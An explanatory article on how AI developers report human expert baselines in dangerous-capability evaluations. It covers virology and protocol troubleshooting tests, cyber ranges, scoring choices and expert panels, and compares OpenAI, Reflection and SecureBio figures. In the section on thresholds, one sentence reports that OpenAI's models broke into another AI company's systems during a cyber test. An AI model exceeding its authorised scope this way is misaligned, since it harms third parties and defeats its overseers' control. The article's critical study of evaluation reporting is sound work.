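# Human expert baselines in AI developers' dangerous-capability reports

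## What an expert baseline is and why developers report one

An expert baseline is the score or completion time of a stated group of human specialists on a test, used as a comparison for an AI model that takes the same test. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report these baselines when they check whether a new model has skills that could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. For example, a developer that writes that its model "exceeds experts" at diagnosing failed laboratory work is comparing the model with an expert baseline.

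Such a sentence usually appears in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which a developer publishes alongside a model to give the results of its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is a typical example. Its first twenty pages cover matters such as refusals, factual errors and bias. A long part on "Preparedness" follows, with results on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to speed up AI research. The amount of detail about each test varies a good deal. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard of 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests because they found little consistency between reports and often too little information about how a developer had run a test.

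### Two families of test

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model has skills that could help cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill such as writing good sonnets doesn't meet that standard, but the ability to tell a beginner why his virology experiment keeps failing might.

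That is roughly what the biology tests look for. The typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the model has to work out why. For one of its tests OpenAI starts from well-known published procedures: each question contains a procedure with a gross error in it, describes what happened in the lab as a result, and asks for the fix. For another, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online, then planted subtler errors. People tend to learn this kind of thing at the bench, from their own failures, and seldom write it down. If the lack of it holds back a would-be attacker, then a model that supplies it removes an obstacle. (All of this happens on paper. Nobody picks up a pipette.)

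Cyber tests are closer to the real activity because a model can do the hacking itself. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a program or on a server, and the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve it. The tester can easily check whether the model has found the string. OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common attack tools and uses publicly available challenges, such as breaking into a web application or recovering an encrypted message.

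A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a whole attack, chaining several weaknesses together. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tried GPT-5.5 on a 32-step range that mimics a corporate network. An expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete the range, and the model completed it in one of ten attempts. The 20-hour figure is an estimated completion time rather than a score, but it serves as an expert baseline because readers can use it to see how much human work the model matched.

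### How a test counts an answer

Biology questions come in three formats. In a harmless example, a student runs a PCR, the standard reaction for copying DNA, and gets no product.

- Single-select: the question lists five possible causes, and the model picks the one that is correct.
- Multiple-response: the question lists five possible causes, and the model must choose all the correct ones and no others.
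- Open-ended: the question lists nothing. The model writes its own diagnosis, and a person or another model grades it.

Blind guessing earns 20% on the single-select version. On the multiple-response version, there are 31 ways to tick at least one of five boxes, so guessing earns about 3%. On the open-ended version, it earns almost nothing if the grader is strict. McCaslin and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions can contain accidental clues to the right option, and that scores on them may correlate poorly with scores on open-ended questions. Some test designers have found multiple-response questions harder than open-ended ones for language models, which can make up for thin knowledge with fluent writing when they answer freely.

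Cyber tasks raise a different problem, because testers often let a model attempt a task more than once. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model gets five attempts at each of ten tasks and solves seven of the tasks, its pass@5 is 70%.

Repetition helps a lot. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

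$$1-(1-p)^k$$

so a task that the model solves only one time in five (*p* = 0.2) counts as solved with probability 67% at five attempts and 93% at twelve. Real results move less than this, because tasks differ. On UK AISI's expert-level tasks, as OpenAI relates, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% at pass@1 and 90.5% at pass@5. Had every task been equally hard, five attempts would have brought it above 99%. The shortfall suggests that a few tasks resist the model however often it tries.

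The right *k* depends on what the tester wants to know. OpenAI uses pass@12 for its CTF tasks, where a single success shows that the model has the skill. It uses pass@1 for a test on web application flaws, on the grounds that frequent failures raise an attacker's costs and make the attacker easier to detect.

### Why 45% says little by itself

A model's test score is hard to interpret without an expert score to compare it with. A score of 45% on a troubleshooting test would be a fail in most schools, but the questions may be so hard that most working scientists fail too. On the virology test in the GPT-5.5 report, 45% would be about twice the median expert's score, while on another test in the same report it would be nine points below the expert score. This is part of why the verdicts on experts in that report conflict. Readers also can't assume that 100% is the highest achievable score.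 McCaslin and colleagues quote an observation that models' scores on several well-known biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which points to errors in the benchmarks themselves.

So the score needs a comparison, and human experts are only one of those OpenAI uses. For general knowledge of biochemistry, it compares GPT-5.5 with the previous model. It decided in advance that a jump of 30% would call for a closer look, and the actual gain was 1.35 points. For the design of DNA sequences, it compares the model with a free piece of software and sets the threshold at beating that software 80% of the time. Both comparisons are sensible, since the first shows how much has changed since the last release and the second shows whether the model adds anything to a tool that anyone can download.

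Neither shows how good the model is in terms an outsider can understand. A comparison with experts does this better, and McCaslin and colleagues give two reasons for preferring it. First, people in the field often treat expert-level performance as the mark of high competence. Second, human performance stays roughly constant, while a comparison with the latest models goes out of date every few months.

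Developers also have reason to report an expert baseline because a model might give attackers expert help they could not otherwise get. In a sample passage that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers to imitate, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and they lack specialised laboratory technique. If they cannot find a virologist to help them, they might turn to the model instead. Comparing the model with virologists is therefore a natural first step, though it does not show whether the group could act on the model's advice.

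### Taking "exceeds experts" apart

The sentence "the model exceeds experts" looks like a single fact. It has five parts, and a reader who wants to check it needs an answer on each:

1. Which people?
2. On which items?
3. Under which conditions?
4. Summarised how?
5. Against which model score?

In an invented example, a developer gives a hundred troubleshooting questions to five biologists, who score 20%, 30%, 30%, 50% and 60%. Its model scores 45%, which is above the biologists' average of 38% but below the two best scores. Whether the model beats the expert baseline therefore depends on which of these the developer uses as the baseline.

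The same model can exceed or fall short of the same five biologists, depending on how the developer defines the baseline. The biologists' median score was 30% and their average was 38%, and the model beat both. But two of the five beat the model, so a developer that set the baseline at the 80th percentile of its experts would have to report that the model fell short. A consensus baseline, for which the five pool their answers, might be higher still, since one person's knowledge can fill another's gaps.

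The result also depends on which experts are recruited. Perhaps the two high scorers work with the relevant techniques every week, while the other three have doctorates in neighbouring fields. A model that may well beat all five people in a group with such doctorates may lose to all five in a group that uses the techniques weekly, though both groups are "experts". McCaslin and colleagues point out that the word leaves much room for interpretation and could include expertise with little bearing on the threat in question.

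The experts and the model may be scored on different questions even when the test has the same name. Testing people is expensive, so a developer may give them a shortened version, or grade each expert only on questions from their own speciality. Grading by speciality would probably raise the scores of all five of these biologists, perhaps past 45%, while the model would still have to answer every question.

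Conditions include what testers call elicitation, the effort made to get the best performance out of a model or a person. For people, this means time, pay, and whether they may look things up. An expert with ten minutes and no internet sets a lower baseline than the same expert with an afternoon and a library. For models, it means prompts, tools and computing time. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 kept improving on its cyber tasks up to the limit AISI had set on how much text the model could process. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on what the model might do with more elicitation. A model that scores below experts under one set-up could therefore score above them under another.

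The model's own score also depends on how the developer runs the model and counts its answers. The score can be the average over many runs or the best of them, pass@1 or pass@5. Sometimes a model declines to answer a question because of its safety training, and the developer has to decide whether to count the refusal as a wrong answer. On one biology test, OpenAI calculates the score both ways, counting refusals as failures and then as successes. On that same test, GPT-5.5 scores below the expert baseline, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model in a setting that uses more computing power, scores just above it.

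A change to any one of the five can therefore reverse the verdict. McCaslin and colleagues drew up reporting criteria that cover most of them. They ask developers to state how many people took the test, what qualified them, how they were recruited and how the developer drew out their best performance, and to disclose any important difference between the human test and the model's. Because the criteria cover only reporting, a developer could meet all of them with a badly chosen group of experts, but readers would at least be able to see that the choice was poor.

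### The thresholds behind the tests

Developers run these tests because their safety policies require them to act on the results. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which such a policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds under other names.

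| Threshold | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with lab equipment attached, make a biological threat without human intervention |
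| OpenAI, High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal alone |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
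| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help attackers to make and use novel chemical or biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections; each risk area has its own levels |

OpenAI's definitions don't include test scores, so a developer that cites an expert baseline still has to explain how the baseline relates to the definition. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in both areas. The first model at Critical in cyber came in September 2026, with *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement about its next large model. The definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a new version of the framework was on the way, after OpenAI's models had broken into another AI company's systems during a cyber test.

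## Recording what each report says about its biology experts

Checking a claim about experts starts with clerical work. Before anyone can argue about whether a baseline is fair, somebody has to find it in the model report and copy it down, and the pieces are rarely in one place. The number of questions may be in one paragraph and the experts' score under a chart, while the score itself comes from another organisation's paper. One sheet per test keeps the pieces together. It needs eight entries:

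- the version of the test, including its answer format
- the number of items
- how many experts took it, and what qualified them
- the statistic (median, average, consensus or percentile)
- the value of that statistic
- who measured it
- how the developer scored the model, and what the model got
- the developer's verdict

The sheet should keep the developer's wording even where it looks wrong. If the developer wrote "median" but the checker suspects the figure is an average, the sheet should read "median", with the suspicion in a note beside it. Otherwise the next reader can't tell whether a mistake is the developer's or the copyist's.

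For blank entries, "not stated" means somebody read the relevant part of the report and the information isn't there. "Not checked" means nobody looked, so it implies nothing about the developer.

The sheet also needs a date, because developers edit reports that they publish as web pages. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists revisions on three dates within a month of release. One revision corrected scores on a health test that OpenAI had run with a faulty configuration.

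### The GPT-5.5 report, entry by entry

OpenAI chose four biology tests to compare GPT-5.5 with experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and writes tests for AI models, supplied the virology test's questions. ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test from the research lab FutureHouse. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, helped write the tacit-knowledge test, which covers know-how that people seldom write down.

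| | Virology troubleshooting | ProtocolQA | Tacit knowledge | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Multiple choice, kind not stated | Open-ended, adapted from multiple choice | Multiple choice, unpublished | Open-ended, from unpublished lab procedures |
| Items | 350 | 108 | Not stated | 156 (52 procedures, three questions each) |
| Experts | "Domain expert", number not stated | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of lab work | Not stated | 12 independent PhD experts |
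| Statistic | Median | Consensus | Consensus | 80th percentile |
| Value | 22.1% | 54% | 80% | 36.4% |
| Who measured it | Not stated | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Model score | Chart only | Chart only | Chart, plus 81.67% for GPT-5.5 Pro | Chart only |
| Verdict | All models exceed the baseline | All models underperform it | GPT-5.5 below, GPT-5.5 Pro just above | None |

The text contains no score for GPT-5.5 itself on any of the four tests, so readers have to estimate from a bar chart how far the model fell short on ProtocolQA or exceeded the expert baseline in virology. OpenAI calls 36.4% an "indicative threshold" on TroubleshootingBench but doesn't say whether the model passed it.

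The tacit-knowledge column has the least information. It gives a consensus score of 80% for a group of experts, but not the size of the group or the number of questions. OpenAI supplied the number of questions five months later, in the Astra report. There were 60, each with four options, so the experts' 80% is 48 right answers and GPT-5.5 Pro's 81.67% is 49, a lead of one question.

The same column includes OpenAI's statement, made after counting refusals both ways, that GPT-5.5 falls below the baseline "when we exclude refusals". This might mean dropping the refused questions from the total or crediting the model for them. The two methods would give different scores, so the phrase is best copied word for word.

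The virology "median" of 22.1% most needs a note. In the Astra report, OpenAI traced the figure to SecureBio's paper on the test, and by that account it is the mean accuracy of 36 virology experts. A mean and a median can differ, as they did for the five invented biologists in the previous section. The error doesn't affect the verdict here, because SecureBio measured a pre-release GPT-5.5 at 52.0% on the test, and an expert who did better than 78% of the group scored only 30.8%. But readers who trust the label will believe that half of the experts scored below 22.1%, which doesn't follow from a mean.

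The number of questions in the same test also needs a note, because it varies between sources. OpenAI used 350 for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio describes its test as having 322, as does OpenAI's Astra report. OpenAI was probably still using an older edition in April 2026. If so, the model and the experts did not answer quite the same questions.

### Below the experts and above all of them

OpenAI writes that all its models underperform experts on ProtocolQA. Four pages later, it reports that SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5 before release, found that the model did better than every human expert. Readers who skim the report could come away with either message.

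Both results can be true. SecureBio used its own four tests: the virology test, a molecular biology test, a test on human pathogens, and World-Class Biology, which tests very rare knowledge with free-form answers. Their questions differ from ProtocolQA's, and different people answered them. SecureBio also compared the model with each expert separately and found that it beat them all, whereas OpenAI compared the model with a consensus, which can score higher than any single member. A model could therefore beat each of OpenAI's nineteen scientists and still lose to their consensus. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-5.5 did so, because OpenAI published no individual scores.

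SecureBio's own write-up of the assessment also contains some qualifications that OpenAI's summary lacks. Experts often answered only a subset of the questions. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, and one expert who answered just two questions scored higher. If each question is marked right or wrong, a score on two questions can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so comparing the model with that expert gives almost no information about either. A comparison with "all expert human scores" may therefore rest on very few answers in some cases.

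SecureBio's result therefore needs its own sheet, with "highest individual score" as the statistic. If a checker merges it with OpenAI's four tests, the sheet will show a false contradiction.

### The newest reports

The same sheet works for reports from other developers, though the columns must be narrower to fit several reports on one page. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is useful to read alongside OpenAI's report on Astra. Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it, and the company tested it on recent releases of SecureBio's tests. For Astra, the score in brackets counts refusals as right answers.

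| Report and test | Items | Experts | Human score | Who measured it | Model score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, virology | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31%, estimated 80th percentile (mean 22.1%) | SecureBio | 55.78% (63.11%) | Above |
| Astra, ProtocolQA | 108 | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of lab work | 54%, "80th percentile" | OpenAI | 41.36% (45.37%) | Below |
| Astra, tacit knowledge | 60 | Not stated | 80%, consensus | Not stated | 63.33% (90.00%) | Above after adjusting for refusals |
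| Astra, TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD experts | 36.4%, 80th percentile | OpenAI | 48.44% (63.46%) | Above |
| Beam, molecular biology | 200 | "Expert biologists", number not stated | Median somewhere below 33% | SecureBio | 48.5% | Above |
| Beam, virology, text only | 107 | "Experts", number not stated | 21.1%, statistic not stated | Not stated | 52% | Above |
| Beam, human pathogens | 100 | "Expert biologists", number not stated | Median somewhere below 31% | SecureBio | 61% | Above |
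| Beam, World-Class Biology | 96 | PhD-level biologists, number not stated | Mean somewhere below 14% | SecureBio | 37.9% | Above |
| Newest reports of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

OpenAI puts Astra's scores in the text, which is a clear improvement on the GPT-5.5 report. It gives each score twice, once counting refusals as wrong and once counting them as right. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra gets 63% by the first method, which is below the experts, and 90% by the second, which is above them. These percentages fit 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio uses a third method, which leaves out refused questions and would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, if those counts are right.

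OpenAI defends the generous method as a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. That seems reasonable for a safety test, since a clever user may get around a refusal. But the method marks the model correct on sixteen questions it refused to answer, and the experts get no such credit for questions they decline. A checker should record both scores.

In the Beam report, Reflection writes that, according to SecureBio, 33% accuracy "exceeds the median score" of expert biologists on the molecular biology test. Read literally, this means the median is below 33%, and it could be 32% or 20%. Reflection then subtracts 33 from Beam's 48.5 and reports a lead of 15.5 percentage points over the human reference, but the literal reading only supports a lead of at least 15.5 points over the median expert. The same goes for the human-pathogen test and World-Class Biology. For the text-only virology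 questions, Reflection writes only that experts scored 21.1%, which could be an average, a median or something else.

The expert baseline counts toward OpenAI's biology rating but has very little effect on Reflection's, a larger difference than the verdict column shows. Astra scores above the threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests, and OpenAI takes this as a reason to treat the model as High in biology as a precaution. Reflection's model beats its human references on all four tests, by 30 points on the human-pathogen test, yet the company rates its biological risk as "Limited" because the rating depends on a comparison with other open-weight models. All thirteen models in the comparison, including Beam, beat the experts on that test, so Reflection reasons that one more makes no material difference.

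### OpenAI's baselines from o3 to Astra

Filling in the sheet for several releases from one developer reveals changes that no single report mentions. OpenAI is the obvious choice because it has used some of the same tests since at least April 2025.

In its report on o3, OpenAI (2025) gave two human scores on ProtocolQA for the nineteen scientists, a consensus of 54% and a median of 42%. One version of o3, which could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse unsafe requests, beat the median but not the consensus. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, repeated both figures that December, and the models it covers scored below both. By the GPT-5.5 report in April 2026, OpenAI had dropped the median. In the Astra report in September, OpenAI still gives the 54%, for the same 108 questions and nineteen scientists with the same qualifications, but now calls it the 80th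 percentile.

With nineteen people, the consensus and the 80th percentile could be the same figure, but OpenAI doesn't mention this, and a mistake in one of the labels seems more likely. It is hard to say which label is right, because the older one appears in three reports, but the report with the newer one describes the virology baseline more carefully than earlier reports did.

The missing median would have helped readers interpret Astra's result. The model scored 41.36% on ProtocolQA, or 45.37% with refusals counted as correct. Both scores are below the 54% figure, but the old median was 42%, so whether Astra beats the median expert depends on how a few refusals are counted. Astra could fairly be described as about as good as the typical scientist in the group, but a reader of the Astra report can't work that out without the median.

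A similar thing happened on the tacit-knowledge test. In the o3 report, OpenAI gave both the experts' 80th-percentile score, 63%, and their consensus score, 80%. No model reached the consensus score, but every model in the report's chart except the small o3-mini beat the 80th percentile. So in the spring of 2025, readers could see that OpenAI had models that outscored about four-fifths of the experts on this test. The reports on GPT-5.5 and Astra give only the consensus score.

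Three of the four thresholds in the Astra report are now labeled "80th percentile", so OpenAI seems to be settling on that statistic. The exception is the tacit-knowledge test, even though OpenAI published an 80th-percentile score of 63% for it in 2025. If the report had used that score, Astra's 63.33% would have been level with the experts before any adjustment for refusals.

OpenAI's o3 report gives an average human score of 40% on the single-select form of the virology test. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 reports give a "median" of 22.1%, which is lower because it comes from the harder multiple-response form. The Astra report keeps 22.1% as background, now labelled a mean, and sets the threshold at 31%, rounded up from the 78th-percentile expert's score of 30.8%. Astra exceeds the new threshold by more than 24 points, so the change doesn't affect its result. It could matter for a weaker model,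 since a score of 25% would have exceeded the 22.1% in the April report but fallen short of the 31% in the September one.

TroubleshootingBench was not among the o3 tests but had been added by the GPT-5.2 report. Its 80th-percentile expert score is 36.4% in that report and in those for GPT-5.5 and Astra. OpenAI now thinks that this test and the tacit-knowledge test may be close to saturation, with models scoring too near the top for the tests to separate them, and is considering retiring both. That would leave only ProtocolQA and the virology test with an expert baseline.

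Experts also help set pass marks in these reports, which is easy to confuse with providing a baseline. For Astra, OpenAI introduced three new tests of biological design skills that bear on its Critical threshold, and it set the pass marks partly by asking 14 outside experts what score would be worrying. As far as the report shows, none of those experts took the tests, so the sheet should have "none" under human score.

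Opinions of this kind can change. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI set the worrying score at 50% on a protein test and 80% on the DNA design test. The Astra report, which retires both tests, gives the thresholds used "in the past" as 30% and 90% respectively, and attributes them to a survey of 20 experts. OpenAI may have revised the numbers between the two releases. Astra scored 0% and 11%, below both sets of thresholds, so the difference did not affect the result this time.

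### An audit of three reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) kept this sort of record on a larger scale in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They covered three reports from the spring of 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked each chemical or biological test in each report against STREAM, the reporting standard introduced in the previous section, and marked every applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

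Two of the three reviewers graded most of the tests independently. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for objections. Only one person made the first pass through the Gemini report, for lack of time. The three had also helped write STREAM, the standard they were grading the companies against, and they concede that reasonable people could disagree with some of their marks.

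Of the 23 criteria in the tally, 16 were satisfied at least partly by at least one company, and eight were satisfied in full. But no company came close to that on any single test. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No company published a sample question, a full description of how it prompted the models, or what results would have led it to a different conclusion about risk.

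All three companies used some edition of SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI and Anthropic included a human score for it. Google DeepMind did not, though it was the only one of the three to include confidence intervals. Its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests and showed the new model doing somewhat better.

Reed and colleagues then redrew the chart with expert scores from three publicly available papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Knowing this is very different from knowing that the model beats its predecessor, and Google DeepMind could have reported it after an afternoon of research.

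Reed and colleagues point out that at least one of the six comparisons in the redrawn chart unfairly favors the model, because the experts took the multiple-response version of the virology test and Gemini took an easier multiple-choice version. They also found that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used an early edition of the test with slightly different questions, which fits the stray count of 350 in OpenAI's later reports. Adding a human score from a paper takes little work, but somebody still has to check that it comes from the same version of the test.

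OpenAI has since fixed some of the problems that the audit criticised. Reed and colleagues noted that the company set indicative thresholds internally and urged it to share them. The Astra report gives one for each of the four tests, and its virology entry now includes the answer format, the number of experts and the source of the human score. OpenAI still doesn't say how many of the four thresholds a model must pass to count as High. Astra passed three and counted as High, but it is unclear whether two would have been enough. The company also now publishes fewer human scores on ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge test than it did in the report that the audit examined.

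Reflection took its human scores from the organisation that wrote the tests, which was the easiest of the audit's recommendations to follow. It also warns that the human scores on two of the tests come from experts who answered subsets of the questions in their own fields, but it leaves out the number of experts for all four tests.

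## Recruiting and testing the experts

Most human scores in these reports come from panels of 9 to 36 people, and testers document some panels much better than others.

### The virology test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has one of the better-documented panels. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio explains that it asked for at least a year of graduate-level research because it wanted questions from people who had done the lab work themselves. The virologists it found had just under six years on average. It reached many of them by email and others at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where it was easier to explain the project.

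These 68 contributors wrote more than 500 questions from their own lab experience. Other experts reviewed each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other, and SecureBio removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the test, gives 57 contributors rather than 68, perhaps because it leaves out people whose questions were removed.

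The 36 virologists whose answers produced the human score each answered questions in their claimed fields of expertise. According to AI Frontiers, none received a question they had written or reviewed, which suggests that some of the 36 had written others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of beginners that SecureBio staff co-wrote, reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except a language model or a colleague.

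The virologists' average score of 22.1% was lower than SecureBio had expected. The multiple-response scoring is harsh, with four to ten statements to judge in each question. The answer key is also the agreed view of a few virologists, so an expert who would solve the problem differently loses the mark. SecureBio mentions a few cases in which AI models' answers consistently differ from the key, some of which may be errors in the key. The 22.1% average therefore doesn't mean that virologists fail at four out of five problems in their own labs.

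### ProtocolQA and OpenAI's two panels

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's collection of biology tests. PhD-level scientists averaged 79% on the original multiple-choice version, while OpenAI's 19 scientists had a median of 42% on the open-ended version. The format probably explains much of the difference, but OpenAI also tested different people, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the format's effect.

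OpenAI says only that the experts on its panel had a PhD and over a year of lab experience. The lab experience adds little to the PhD, because a doctorate in experimental biology usually involves several years in the lab. OpenAI doesn't state the experts' fields, how it found them, what it paid them, how long they had for the test, or whether they could use the web or an AI model.

The people who wrote the questions for OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench had PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering, but OpenAI doesn't give the fields of the twelve people who took the test. A virologist answering questions on protein engineering is close to a generalist, and OpenAI doesn't say whether test-takers had to answer questions outside their fields.

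The most important detail OpenAI omits is the time limit. SecureBio's experts had at least 15 minutes per question. At that rate, the test's 156 questions would take 39 hours, so OpenAI either hired each expert for a full working week, gave them less time per question, or split the questions between them. Experts who were rushed would score lower, and OpenAI now uses this panel's score of 36.4% as a threshold.

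Human scores from two older tests also still circulate. AI Frontiers gives an expert average of 60% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers theory, and 38% on BioLP-bench, which covers mistakes in lab procedures, but doesn't describe how the experts were tested. BioLP-bench used graduate students because PhD-level scientists were too expensive. The students scored 38%, while LAB-Bench's scientists scored 79% on ProtocolQA, probably because BioLP-bench is harder. OpenAI's o1-preview model had a similar gap, scoring 36% on BioLP-bench and 81% on ProtocolQA. UK AISI also compares models with people who have PhDs, and the same questions about recruitment and testing apply to its panels.

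### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a panel. Most of its authors work at SecureBio. It tests whether a model can carry out biological work on a computer rather than answer questions about it. The three tasks, which all involve writing code, are designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, getting a DNA order past a seller's security screening, and programming a robot that moves liquids between tubes.

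Experts needed a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. They also needed at least a year of experience in molecular biology or cloning (copying pieces of DNA) and two years of programming in Python. Liu and colleagues checked their CVs. Each expert had up to five hours per task and received $200 for finishing it, provided they made a "reasonable effort". They were not allowed to use AI.

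Twelve people averaged 33% on the first task, thirteen averaged 22% on the second, and nine averaged 20% on the third. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as bad indentation before marking the work, and they left out two unfinished submissions.

The experts worked 175 hours in all, an average of nearly 4.9 hours for each of the 36 submissions, including the unfinished ones. Almost everyone seems to have used up the time allowed, so a longer limit might well have raised the scores.

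The averages also hide a split within the panel. On the DNA-fragment task, a model that averaged 75% came in at the 58th percentile of the experts, a model that averaged 76% came in at the 92nd, and a model with a perfect score was still at the 92nd. With twelve experts, that means seven scored below 75%, four scored about 75%, and one got everything right. Those five account for the whole of the panel's average:

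$$\frac{4 \times 75\% + 1 \times 100\% + 7 \times 0\%}{12} \approx 33\%$$

The other seven must therefore have scored about zero. On the screening task, the lowest seven of the thirteen averaged under 5%, judging from the published figures. Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on every task, but on these two tasks the median expert got almost nothing right.

Given their training, the seven people probably knew something useful about joining DNA fragments. Some of their errors were biological and others were in the programming. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally design fragments with dedicated software or by hand, rather than write a program. They also suspect that feedback after the first task would have helped by letting people spend more time checking their answers and less on background research. The averages are best treated as a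 lower bound on what people with this training can do.

The table sets the four main panels side by side, with "not stated" and "not checked" used as before.

| | Virology Capabilities Test | ProtocolQA, open-ended | TroubleshootingBench | ABC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | 19 | 12 | 12, 13 and 9 on the three tasks |
| Qualifications | Expert virologists | PhD, over a year of lab work | PhD | PhD or equivalent, a year of molecular biology, two years of Python |
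| Match to questions | Fields each expert claimed | Not stated | Not stated | Entry requirements only |
| Recruitment | Conference and email, at least for the question writers | Not stated | Not stated | Probably a freelance marketplace |
| Time | 15–30 minutes a question | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 5 hours a task |
| Tools | Anything except AI and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Python rather than DNA design software |
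| AI help | Banned | Not stated | Not stated | Banned |
| Checks on AI use | Not checked | Not stated | Not stated | Screenshots, comparison with AI answers |
| Pay | Not checked | Not stated | Not stated | $200 a task |
| Checks on effort | Not checked | Not stated | Not stated | Pay depended on reasonable effort |
| Score | Mean 22.1% | Median 42%, consensus 54% | 80th percentile 36.4% | Means 33%, 22% and 20% |

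### Specialists or generalists

To measure how much specialist knowledge raises the expert score, a tester would have to give the same questions to specialists and to biologists from other fields. Zhang and colleagues come fairly close, but their comparison group had hardly any background in biology. They gave 60 of the virology questions to ten people, including graduates in film, English literature and creative writing.

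With the web but without AI, these beginners averaged 5.1%, not much better than guessing, while the experts averaged 22.2%. Biologists from other fields would presumably score somewhere between the two groups, so choosing generalists over specialists could lower this baseline by 17 points at most. The actual effect is probably smaller, but it could still be large relative to a baseline of 22%. For example, if generalists scored 12%, a panel split evenly between them and the specialists would average 17%.

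On SecureBio's human-pathogen test, the beginners scored 10.4% and the experts scored 31.0%. On ABC-Bench's DNA-fragment task, people who could program but had little experience of biological experiments scored 17% and the PhDs scored 33%, a gap about as wide. Only a few people in each group did the DNA-fragment task, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

SecureBio matched questions to virologists using the areas of expertise they reported themselves. Someone who has used a technique only twice can still list it and then struggle with the questions. If several people did this, the 22.1% score is a little lower than true specialists would get. A tester could check expertise by asking for publications, or for the number of times the expert has performed the procedure in the past year.

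### How long, and with what to hand

Extra time seems to help some people more than others. In Zhang and colleagues' study, beginners could spend up to 90 minutes on a virology question, three to six times as long as the experts had, and had to record their best answer every half hour. Beginners working without AI hardly improved their answers from one checkpoint to the next on most of the tests, because they didn't know enough to use the extra time.

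Experts may be different, since a virologist who is stuck knows what to search for. The 175 hours on ABC-Bench suggest that its experts could have used more time, but it is unclear whether the same is true of the virology test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting both the time limit and the time people spent on a typical question. Raising the virology test's limit to two hours would change little if most of SecureBio's experts submitted their answers after ten minutes, but it might change a lot if most were still working at the half hour.

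Without web access, experts would probably score only slightly lower on the virology test, because SecureBio had removed the questions that a web search could answer. Their scores could drop much more on a public test. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found LAB-Bench questions posted in full online, as well as questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. The researchers ended data collection early for Humanity's Last Exam and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. Anyone who looked anyway would have inflated the human score.

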